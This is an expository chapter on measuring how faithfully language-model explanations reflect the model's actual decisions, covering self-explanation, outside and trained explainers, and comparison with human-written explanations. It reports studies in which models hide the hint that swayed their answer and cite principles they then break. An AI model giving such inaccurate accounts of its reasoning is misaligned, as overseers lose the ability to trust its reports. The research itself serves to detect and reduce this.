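FaithLM's explainer is a general-purpose model with no special knowledge of the target. In other studies, the target explained its own decisions. A researcher with enough examples can also train a model to write the explanations.

An outside model is easy to replace, and it can explain targets that write badly or don't write at all. The target contains whatever produced the decision and may be able to report some of it. A trained explainer can learn from thousands of examples, too many to fit in a prompt. Researchers have measured some of these advantages and found that the target's advantage over outside models is real but small.

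### Swapping the explanations

Suppose GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both answer that a patient has heart disease, and each explains why. A predictor must then guess what GPT-5.2 will answer about a slightly different patient. If GPT-5.2 has some access to its own reasons, its explanation should help the predictor more than Gemini's.

Mayne and colleagues ran this comparison on their seven datasets. They replaced each target's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models from each family and left out predictors from the explainer's family. The table shows the Normalized Simulatability Gain, the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed.

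| Target's family | Target's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the target's own explanations helped predictors more than those from other models, even stronger ones, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small. Predictors without explanations were wrong about 28% of the time, so a difference of 4.3 points amounts to roughly one more correct guess in 100, and 1.7 points to one in 200. Explanations from other models provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the target's own.

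One example shows why a model's own explanation can predict its decisions better than another model's explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors guessed the target's answer correctly when they had its own explanation, and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

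Mayne and colleagues see the results as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage can't come only from some models rereading their earlier reasoning when they explain an answer. The Gemma models don't write out their reasoning before they answer and still had an advantage, and giving GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more room to reason didn't consistently increase theirs.

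A less demanding interpretation is that models have stable habits. A model that gives a lot of weight to time at the company will tend to mention it when asked for reasons, and will also react to it in the next case. Similarly, a doctor who always looks at blood pressure first will tend to cite it, even without remembering how they reached a particular diagnosis. The set-up may also have helped the targets. The researchers varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, and an explanation that came first could have influenced the answer, which another model's explanation cannot do.

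The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that external methods cannot replicate the advantage of self-knowledge, because the outside models never tried to explain the target. Each had explained its own answer, which was identical to the target's, and the researchers reused that explanation. An outside explainer that can study the target's behaviour has much more to work with. For example, a list of behaviour rules raised GPT-4's success with the rescue workers from 0% to 90%.

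The experiment was also easier for the outside models because they had all given the same answer as the target. They never had to explain an answer they disagreed with, a common difficulty that tends to make explainers start correcting the answer.

### What the target leaves out

A model can also fail to mention an obvious influence when it explains its answer. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C." If a model switched to the hinted answer, they asked it why. Both open and commercial models mostly gave explanations that did not mention the hint.

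To correct this, Alon and colleagues found the words in the question that had contributed most to the answer. As the model wrote its explanation, they increased its attention to those words in three of its middle layers. Explanations then mentioned the hint more often, with no training. Increasing attention too much made the text repetitive, so they used the strongest setting that kept it readable. The method needs access to the target's internals, so customers of a commercial model cannot use it.

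An outside explainer would see the hint too. Whichever model writes the explanation, asking the target again without the hint would show whether the hint had affected its answer.

### Models trained on internal features

Li and colleagues studied whether a model can describe its own internals. Their main target was Llama 3.1 8B. They examined its features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a particular kind of input, such as city names. They inserted a feature directly into the explainer's input and trained the explainer to describe what activates that feature.

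The table shows the results on features that the explainers had not seen in training. In the first column, a judge model scored each description from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference description. The second column covers a harder test, in which the explainers described the target's whole internal state at one word instead of a single feature. Its score is the correlation between the actual activity and the activity that the description implies, multiplied by 100.

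| Explainer | Single features | Whole internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same model as the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target's close relatives did about as well as the target, while a 70B relative, almost nine times the target's size, did worse. The advantage seems to come from internal activity similar to the target's, which a sibling model can share. The 70B model scored 74.1 only after the researchers had fitted a translation between the two models' internal activity. With a translation that started from random values, it scored 63.9.

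Describing a feature is also different from explaining a decision. A description such as "city names" covers what a component responds to in general, but it doesn't establish that the component affected a particular answer.

In another experiment, closer to explaining decisions, Li and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, as Alon and colleagues did, and trained explainers to state whether Qwen3 8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3 8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B after the same kind of training. Without this training, Qwen3 8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed about half the answers.

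Here the target's advantage is 25 points, much larger than in the swap experiment. The task probably accounts for part of the difference. A copy of Qwen can find out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to learn Qwen's answers. The result is still useful to developers because it shows a model can learn to report an influence it would otherwise leave out.

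### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

A trained explainer can work from the target's decisions without access to its internals. In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) built such an explainer from T5-Large, a small language model. They used known rules to generate about 200,000 artificial classification tasks, then trained the model to recover each rule from 10 to 12 labelled examples. The model could then read a similar number of decisions by an unfamiliar classifier and propose a rule in words, such as "If fruit color is red, then apple". The rule covers a group of decisions rather than a single one.

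Menon and colleagues scored each rule on the decisions the explainer had read and on new ones. The first score, which they call faithfulness, only measures how well the rule fits decisions the explainer had already seen. The targets were 12 conventional classifiers that predicted income, reoffending or purchases of travel insurance. Each method could query the target at most 15 times, a severe limit for LIME, which usually needs thousands of queries. Anchors, another older technique, produces if-then rules. The table shows the averages over the 12 classifiers.

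| Method | Matches decisions already seen | Matches new decisions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Anchors | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| MaNtLE, one attempt | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| MaNtLE, best of 20 attempts | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| MaNtLE, best of one attempt per feature | 72.2% | 55.4% |

In the last two rows, MaNtLE wrote several rules and kept the one that best fitted the decisions it had read. This raised the match with those decisions by up to 17 points, but the match with new decisions by only 2. Picking the best of 50 prompts by their scores on the same small sample has the same problem. Anchors predicted new decisions better than MaNtLE did, although the paper's abstract emphasises MaNtLE's higher score on the decisions it had read.

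In a study with 23 online workers, MaNtLE's explanations improved the workers' predictions of the income classifiers' behaviour in 46% of cases and worsened them in 19%. LIME's explanations improved predictions in 15% of cases and worsened them in 38%, even without the limit on queries. But MaNtLE works only on tables of data, makes mistakes with numbers and rarely combines two conditions in one rule.

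In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*, Malladi and Srivastava (2026) train OPeX, an explainer with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good explanations. One part of the reward, recoverability, measures whether an explanation reproduces decisions already seen. The other, simulatability, measures whether it predicts the target's behaviour on new inputs.

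Both parts are useful. In an invented example, the explainer reads 12 of the landlord's repair requests along with the labels the target gave them, and the researcher holds back 10 more.

| Explanation | Seen decisions reproduced | New decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent if the message contains "today" | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 |
| Urgent if the message mentions water | 8 of 12 | 5 of 10 |
| A list of the 12 messages and their labels | 12 of 12 | 5 of 10 |

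If the reward measured only recoverability, the list would get a perfect score. Adding simulatability to the reward favours the rule about "today". The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several explanations of the same decisions and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

OPeX reached about 0.99 for recoverability and 0.85 for simulatability on a mix of tables and texts. It beat MaNtLE, GPT-4o, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and explanations written by people. In user studies, its explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over competent alternatives. These results are the best evidence so far that a small model trained for the job can outperform a large prompted one, though GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are well behind current models.

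The 0.85 is hard to compare with the gains Mayne and colleagues measured. If 0.85 is the share of correct predictions, it corresponds to a Normalized Simulatability Gain of 0.50 when predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations, but 0.25 when they are right 80% of the time without them.

The predictor can also weaken the training signal. The full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states that language models acting as predictors can bypass explanations. If a predictor can guess the target's answer from general knowledge, it will be correct whichever explanation it reads. Every explanation in the group then gets the same reward, and the explainer learns nothing from that case. Inputs on which the target behaves unexpectedly, such as a squeaking door marked urgent, would make better training cases.

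*Translate Policy to Language* trains models to explain automated agents, using rewards from AI feedback instead of the target's behaviour. The feedback simulates how people judge explanations, so training on it may make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

### Training the target to explain itself

The target can also learn from rewards. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) starts from the requirement that an explanation should favour the answer it explains over the alternative. In the paper's example, GPT-4 was asked to justify calling a hotel review genuine and then to justify calling it fake, and it cited the review's very positive language both times.

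Their score, *C*, measures how far an explanation moves the target towards its answer and away from the alternative. It compares the odds of the answer (its probability divided by that of the alternative) before and after the target reads the explanation:

*C* = log(odds after / odds before)

Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 0.60 before reading the explanation and 0.90 after. The odds rise sixfold, from 1.5 to 9, so the score is log 6, about 1.8. An explanation that leaves the probability at 0.60 scores 0. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations from three small models failed the consistency requirement.

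Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to prefer their highest-scoring explanations to their lowest-scoring ones. Consistency rose by 43–292%. To check faithfulness separately, they trained a student model on the target's answers and explanations and measured how well it predicted the target's answers on new reviews. That score rose by only 1.5–9.7%. Consistency can improve much more than faithfulness because a false explanation can be perfectly consistent. In the landlord example, the claim that a ceiling leak can damage the wiring strongly supports "urgent", but the target reacts to the word "today".

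Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, rewarded agreement between what a model states about its behaviour and what it does on separate prompts. They first tested this on a task with known answers, teaching a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, and later asking for those chances. For 40 coins, the model had trained only on flips and had never seen their chances of landing heads. Its answers for these were less accurate than giving the average for every coin (an R² of −0.23, where 1 is a perfect match). After training on agreement with its own flips, R² rose to 0.65, and it was 0.64 for 10 coins left out of this training.

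They then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to state rules for handling sensitive requests, such as those that involve discrimination. The reward came from a panel of judge models that checked whether the model's responses followed its stated rules. Training could change the rules, the responses or both. When it changed the rules, the effect was large:

- A second model used the rules to write requests that the trained model should refuse. It refused 92% of them, up from 36%, and still complied with 99% of the requests that the rules allowed.
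- On 400 borderline requests, the rules' Normalized Simulatability Gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

In early attempts, the model often settled on the rule "be safe", which fit almost any response and predicted nothing. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions and chose judges with conflicting ethical views, who would interpret a vague rule differently. The training also needs some requests that are refused and some that are answered. Qwen3 8B rarely refused anything, so its rules about refusal went untested and remained vague.

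Training the responses instead made the model safer. Attacks from a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%. But this training doesn't explain earlier decisions. If the landlord's model learned to follow its stated rule about leaks, the explanation would be true from then on but still wrong about last week's requests.

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour by accident. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the training explanations describe an earlier version of the model. They trained Qwen3 8B to state how its answer would change without a hint, a first-person framing or a stated role for the user. They penalised changes to its ordinary answers, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched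 the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for framing and 63% for roles. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues found the effect even when they trained a model on another model's explanations. Llama 3.1 8B's correct explanations for the hint questions agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. After training on Llama's explanations, Qwen still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. A developer might therefore be able to reuse one set of explanations for several similar models, but the evidence covers only narrow tasks, each with one kind of influence.

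This suits a developer who plans to release the trained model, but it is a drawback for anyone who trains a copy to explain an existing target. In one set of the hint experiments, the trained model still behaved like the original on only about 80% of questions, so on the rest, a description of its own behaviour would not describe the original's.

Researchers are also trying other training signals. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses existing faithfulness tests as rewards. Anthropic reports that models trained on CHIVE's experiments to predict how prompt edits change their behaviour can also make these predictions in unfamiliar settings. As with refinement, the developer needs to hold out a separate test.

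### Which explainer to use

The choice depends mostly on what access the researcher has and how many decisions need explaining.

| Explainer | Access needed | Cost | Best suited to | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model, prompted | The target's answers, ideally to new inputs too | A few calls per decision | Single decisions and outside audits | Assumes that the target reasons in the usual way |
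| The target, prompted | A way to ask it questions | About one call per decision | Single decisions by a target that writes well | Leaves out influences such as hints |
| A trained copy of the target | Its weights, or a service for training it | Often tens of thousands of examples, then one call per decision | Developers with many similar decisions | Shares the target's habits and may drift from it |
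| A separate trained explainer | A dozen or so answers for each explanation | One long training run, then very little | Repeated decisions that follow a rule | Misses kinds of rule absent from its training |

Training an explainer makes sense only for someone with a steady supply of decisions to explain. MaNtLE took about 25 days to train on one graphics card, although the trained model can explain many targets. A landlord with one disputed request would do better to prompt an existing model and spend the remaining effort testing its explanation.

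An explainer from another company is less likely to share the target's blind spots, but it still can. In the dilemma where GPT-5.2 cited a principle of inaction and then broke it once the sexes were swapped, Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same and gave a similarly misleading explanation. Either model might well have offered the same false principle if asked to explain the other's choice. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree on a reason because it is a common one.

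For a single decision, asking both the target and a model from another family takes little effort. If their explanations differ, a good first experiment is to delete from the input whatever only one of them cites. If both cite the ceiling leak, the landlord should still try a message that doesn't mention a leak.

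## Comparing the explanations with human-written ones

Some datasets come with human-written "golden" explanations, which researchers often treat as the correct answers. Comparing an explainer's text with a golden explanation takes little work, because the golden explanation already exists and nobody has to run the target again. But the people who wrote the golden explanations knew nothing about the target, which limits what the comparison can show.

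### Where golden explanations come from

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw both sentences and the correct label. They highlighted the words that mattered most, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. For a pair about a man leaning over a pickup truck and touching it, the explanation was that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

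The software rejected very short explanations and copies of either sentence. Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women".

ECQA has longer explanations. For *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) hired a private firm to explain the answers to 10,962 multiple-choice questions. The firm's annotators saw each question with its five options and the correct answer. They listed facts that supported the correct option and facts that ruled out the others, then combined the facts into a paragraph.

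One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The human-written reference explanation is that "air" is the best answer because people made frisbees to skim through the air, while a frisbee lands on a roof or in a tree only after play and can be outside or in a park at any time. ECQA's explanations average about 50 words, compared with 7 in CoS-E, an earlier set of explanations for the same questions.

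Explanations called "golden" are sometimes written by a model rather than a person. In *XAL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) needed explanations to train small text classifiers. They gave ChatGPT a text with its correct label, asked for the reason in up to 50 words, and called the result golden. They also gave it wrong labels to produce "unreasonable" explanations. ChatGPT could argue for either label, so whether an explanation counted as golden depended only on the label it was given. Comparing an explainer's output with these explanations measures how closely that output resembles ChatGPT's writing.

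### How good the human texts are

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for pairs in which the first sentence implied the second. In these pairs, the two sentences were often so similar that there was little to explain, and some workers gave only one of several necessary reasons. The researchers also had 11% of the explanations in the whole dataset rewritten because they followed empty templates, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]."

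For ECQA, three judges each checked 100 samples. They gave full marks to 83% of the samples for the facts supporting the right answer, but to 67% for the facts against the wrong ones. In a separate comparison with CoS-E, three judges preferred ECQA's explanation overall for 92 of 100 questions.

Golden explanations can also help a model find the correct answer. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two small language models. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, T5-base.

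| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations in the test only | Explanations in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| CoS-E | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% |

A model that had not trained with e-SNLI's explanations did much worse when given them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the explanations' negative wording caused the drop, since accuracy fell by more than 40 points on pairs whose first sentence was labelled as neither implying nor contradicting the second.

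The near-perfect scores in the last column probably come from label leakage. The frisbee explanation contains the answer, and Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier that predicted e-SNLI labels from the explanations alone with 97% accuracy. The test therefore measures how easily a model can infer the correct answer from the explanation more than it measures whether the reasons are good.

Yao and colleagues argue against treating human explanations as a gold standard, partly because two people can give different explanations that are both correct.

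### Measuring similarity

The simplest measures count shared words, and one of them, BLEU, gave a model's mostly incorrect explanations about the same score as human ones on e-SNLI. Each test pair in that dataset has three human explanations, so Camburu and colleagues could score the third against the other two. The human explanations scored 22.51, and those from an early model scored 22.40 against the same two references. When the researchers graded the model's explanations by hand, counting only pairs that the model had labelled correctly, 35% were correct. Another of their models scored 27.58, higher than the human explanations, with 64% correct.

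BLEU was judged unreliable for this task. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI for evaluation instead compare 50 to 100 golden explanations with the generated ones by hand.

Newer measures cope better with paraphrases:

- A natural-language-inference classifier can compare the two texts, as in FaithLM's check on its contraries. The order can matter. The frisbee explanation supports "Frisbees fly through the air", but that short sentence doesn't support everything in the explanation.
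- A language model rates the similarity of the two texts, for example from one to five.
- BLEURT uses a language model trained on human ratings of text. Its scores run from about −1 to 1, and higher is better.
- BARTScore measures how probable a language model finds the golden text after reading the explanation, and the reverse. Its scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

People can also compare explanations directly, as ECQA's judges did. They can prefer a good explanation that is nothing like the golden one, even though an automatic comparison with the golden text would penalise it.

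### FaithLM's match with the golden texts

The FaithLM paper compares its refined explanations of answers to ECQA questions, and those from two baselines, SelfExp and Self-consistency, with the human-written ones. GPT-3.5 and two inference classifiers, RoBERTa-Large and XLNet-Large, judged whether the content of each pair of texts was similar, dissimilar or unrelated. They rated more of FaithLM's explanations as similar than either baseline's. The paper presents these results only in charts, without exact figures.

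The published prompt for GPT-3.5 defines the first class as "relevant contents" but mistakenly defines both of the others as "irrelevant contents", so GPT-3.5 had no basis for distinguishing dissimilar texts from unrelated ones. This matters little for the main result, which uses only the first class.

The definition of the first class is a bigger problem, because an explanation that contradicts the golden text is still relevant to it and so could count as a match. The prompt also includes an instruction to pay special attention to similar contents, so it's unclear what standard GPT-3.5 applied. The two classifiers don't use this prompt, so the mistake can't have affected their results.

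The prompt also leaves out the question and the target's answer, so GPT-3.5 couldn't check whether an explanation supported that answer.

In a further test, GPT-3.5 rated the similarity from one to five. The paper includes only one rating prompt, which is labeled as the prompt for the check on contraries. It defines one as totally opposite and five as totally the same, so it is unclear what score an unrelated text should get.

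### The length of the golden text

Wang and colleagues compared Cross-Refine's explanations with human-written (golden) ones on three datasets and got the best scores on HealthFC, the medical dataset. They attribute this to length, since HealthFC's human-written explanations are longer than those in ECQA and e-SNLI, and Cross-Refine tends to write long explanations because its prompts include the critic's comments.

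This could happen even if every explanation were correct. Suppose an explainer gives the golden reason for the truck example, that leaning over implies touching, and adds two true sentences about how people lean on things. The extra sentences lower the similarity to a short golden text, which contains nothing like them, but a longer golden text might have covered the same points.

The table shows averages over all 12 combinations of models, including Self-Refine. TIGERScore, the third measure, subtracts points for mistakes that a language model finds in the explanation and doesn't use a golden text. A higher (less negative) score is better on all three measures.

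| Dataset | Length of golden text | BLEURT | BARTScore | TIGERScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | About 16 tokens | −0.77 | −3.54 | −3.91 |
| ECQA | About 64 tokens | −0.53 | −3.80 | −3.22 |
| HealthFC | Longer than both | −0.49 | −3.30 | −1.77 |

The BLEURT averages rise with the length of the golden texts, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. But BARTScore is lower for ECQA than for e-SNLI, although ECQA's golden texts are about four times as long. TIGERScore results are also best for HealthFC, and golden-text length can't affect them because TIGERScore doesn't use golden texts. Length may therefore account for some of the difference, but the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty.

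A better test would score the same explanations against both a short and a long golden text for the same question. ECQA and CoS-E make this possible because they cover the same questions. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to compare scores only within one dataset and between explanations of similar length.

Negative scores are also easy to misread. When Wang and colleagues removed the critic's suggested explanation from the process, BLEURT rose from −0.97 to −0.72. They describe this improvement as a sharp reduction.

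### Reasons for the right answer

The main objection to using golden explanations is that they explain why the right answer is right, which may not be why the target model chose its answer. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they explain the correct answer "in a model oblivious fashion".

One target model may answer "air" to the frisbee question using facts about how frisbees fly, while another may give the same answer because "frisbee" and "air" often appear together. An explainer that repeats the golden explanation gets the same high score for both models.

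Models sometimes get right answers for bad reasons. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model can label 67% of the pairs correctly after reading only the second sentence. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, so the model can guess the label from them. A golden explanation usually describes how the two sentences relate, but a model that never saw the first sentence can't have based its answer on that relation.

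Camburu and colleagues also trained a model to write explanations from the second sentence alone. Only about 7 of 100 explanations were correct, compared with 66 of 100 labels from a similar model. They see this as evidence that explanations are much harder than labels to produce from such shortcuts. This difficulty doesn't apply when a separate model writes the explanation, because it reads both sentences and can easily give the same reason as the human-written explanation, even if the target model used only one sentence.

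The problem is worse when the target is wrong. Suppose the target answers "park" because it associates frisbees with parks. The golden explanation supports "air", so an explanation that matched it would give a false account of the target's answer. In the coins example, the remark that a purse is more practical would probably bring the explanation closer to the golden text.

A similarity score can therefore be higher for an explainer that corrects the target's answers than for one that explains them. In the invented example below, a target answers 500 questions and gets 350 right. One explainer explains all 500 answers, while the other justifies the correct answer instead for many of the questions the target got wrong.

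| | Explains the target's answers | Often corrects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Matches when the target is right | 245 of 350 | 245 of 350 |
| Matches when the target is wrong | 15 of 150 | 90 of 150 |
| All matches | 52% | 67% |

The second explainer leads only because of texts that fail to explain the target's answer. FaithLM's comparison doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so some of its matches may also fail to explain the target's answer.

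Camburu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by grading explanations only when the model's label was correct. In one of their examples, a model gave the wrong label because it did not account for some people facing a camera. Its explanation fitted that label well but would have scored badly against a human-written explanation of the correct label.

### What similarity can still measure

Similarity to a golden text is some evidence that an explanation is sensible and readable, because most golden texts are. A very low similarity score can reveal garbled or irrelevant explanations before anyone pays to test them against the target's behaviour.

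When the target answers correctly, the golden text may also be a reasonable guess at its reasons, since a capable model probably gets many easy questions right for the usual reason. In the swap experiment by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from other models helped almost as much as the target's own, which suggests that different models often share reasons. But the experiment didn't include human-written explanations, and models may share fewer reasons with people than with each other.

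Even if the human-written guess is usually right, matching it shows little about what the explainer knows about this particular target model, because the explainer can easily write the usual reason without knowing anything about that model.

Explanations that don't match the golden text may be more useful than those that do. If the target is right and the explanation is very different from the golden one, either the explanation is bad or the target may have had an unusual reason. In the landlord example, a golden explanation for "urgent" would mention water damage. "The model reacted to the word *today*" is true but would score badly against it, so a researcher who discards low-scoring explanations would lose the most informative one.

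### Judging people and models by the same criteria

Researchers can also compare human and model explanations without treating either as the standard. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) had seven people and six language models answer multiple-choice questions and explain their choices. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both well behind current ones. The dataset, CUBE, contains about 26,000 explanations, mostly from models. It has explanations from both people and models for 440 of the questions.

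The researchers kept explanations of wrong answers. The table shows how often each group chose the right one.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest continuation of a scene | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Identify a logical fallacy | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Answer questions about a passage | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| Grade an English learner's essay | 55.1% | 47.6% |

Two expert evaluators and GPT-4o then judged 920 of the explanations by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation stated a choice and a reason, whether it was grammatical, concise and coherent, and whether any evidence it gave was plausible. An explanation counted as good only if it met every criterion for its type.

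Few explanations from either the models or people were bad. The models' main fault was wordiness, which affected 97% of the bad basic explanations from open models and 99% of those from closed ones. In one example, a model repeated details from the question, although its prompt included an instruction not to. People had less trouble being concise, and their bad explanations mostly lacked coherence.

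The two experts' judgments are less consistent than they first appear. They agreed at 0.86 on a measure that the researchers designed for sorting explanations into types, but the model Command R+ scored 0.83 while assigning 894 of the 920 explanations to a single type, so a high score is easy to get. One expert classified 221 explanations as arguments, meaning attempts to persuade, and the other classified 422 as such. Small differences between the types of explanation that people and models write are therefore hard to trust.

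CUBE compares the quality of explanations written by people and models, but not their faithfulness. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left faithfulness out because it concerns the internal workings of AI models, and they wanted criteria that would suit any task. GPT-4o was told to ignore whether the answer was right, so a clear defence of the wrong essay grade could still count as good. The people also explained their own choices rather than a model's. OPeX's lead over human-written explanations is more relevant to explaining a target model, because its researchers measured how well explanations predicted the target's behaviour.

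### A fairer comparison

The researcher first separates the questions the target answered correctly from those it got wrong, because golden explanations are usable only for the correct answers. For the wrong ones, the researcher can show people the target's actual answer and ask them to explain it. These people should get the same material as the explainer, including any nearby cases, because a person who sees only one question and answer has to guess too.

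Both sets of explanations can then go through the same behavioural tests on the same target. In the contrary test, each explanation should get one attempt, since a refined explanation may already have had 20 attempts. In a simulatability test, the predictor should guess the answers to related questions rather than the original one, because golden explanations often state the answer.

In an invented example, a predictor guesses 140 of 200 answers correctly without explanations, 156 with golden explanations and 160 with the explainer's. The Normalized Simulatability Gain is 16/60, or 0.27, for the golden explanations and 20/60, or 0.33, for the explainer's. A sensible person could therefore provide most of the explainer's gain without knowing the target model, and the explainer's lead of four answers could easily be luck.

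Human-written and model-written explanations must be scored on how well they help predict the same target's answers. Hase and colleagues gave people's explanations a much higher leakage-adjusted score than a model's, but their predictor was guessing the answers of whoever wrote the explanation. Their result therefore doesn't show whether people or models are better at explaining a model.

If people also rate the explanations, they shouldn't know who wrote each one. Aggarwal and colleagues shuffled each pair before showing it to their judges. In this comparison, the researcher also has to remove wording that reveals the source, since an explanation that begins "The model likely selected" didn't come from ECQA.

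A language model judging the explanations should come from a different family than the explainer. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o for an overall verdict on quality, citing evidence that models recognise and favour their own writing. In FaithLM's comparison, GPT-3.5 was both a judge and one of the two explainers.

The explanations should also match in length. The researcher can ask the explainer and every baseline for about 50 words on ECQA, or one sentence on e-SNLI. Shortening long explanations afterwards is worse because it may remove the actual reason.

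Similarity scores also need baselines. Scoring each explanation against the golden text for a different question shows how high an irrelevant text can score. Scoring one person's explanation against another's shows how similar two human explanations usually are, which is easy to do with e-SNLI because it has three explanations for each test pair. An explainer that scores as high as the second person has matched the way people explain the right answer, but only the behavioural tests can show whether it has explained the target model's answer.
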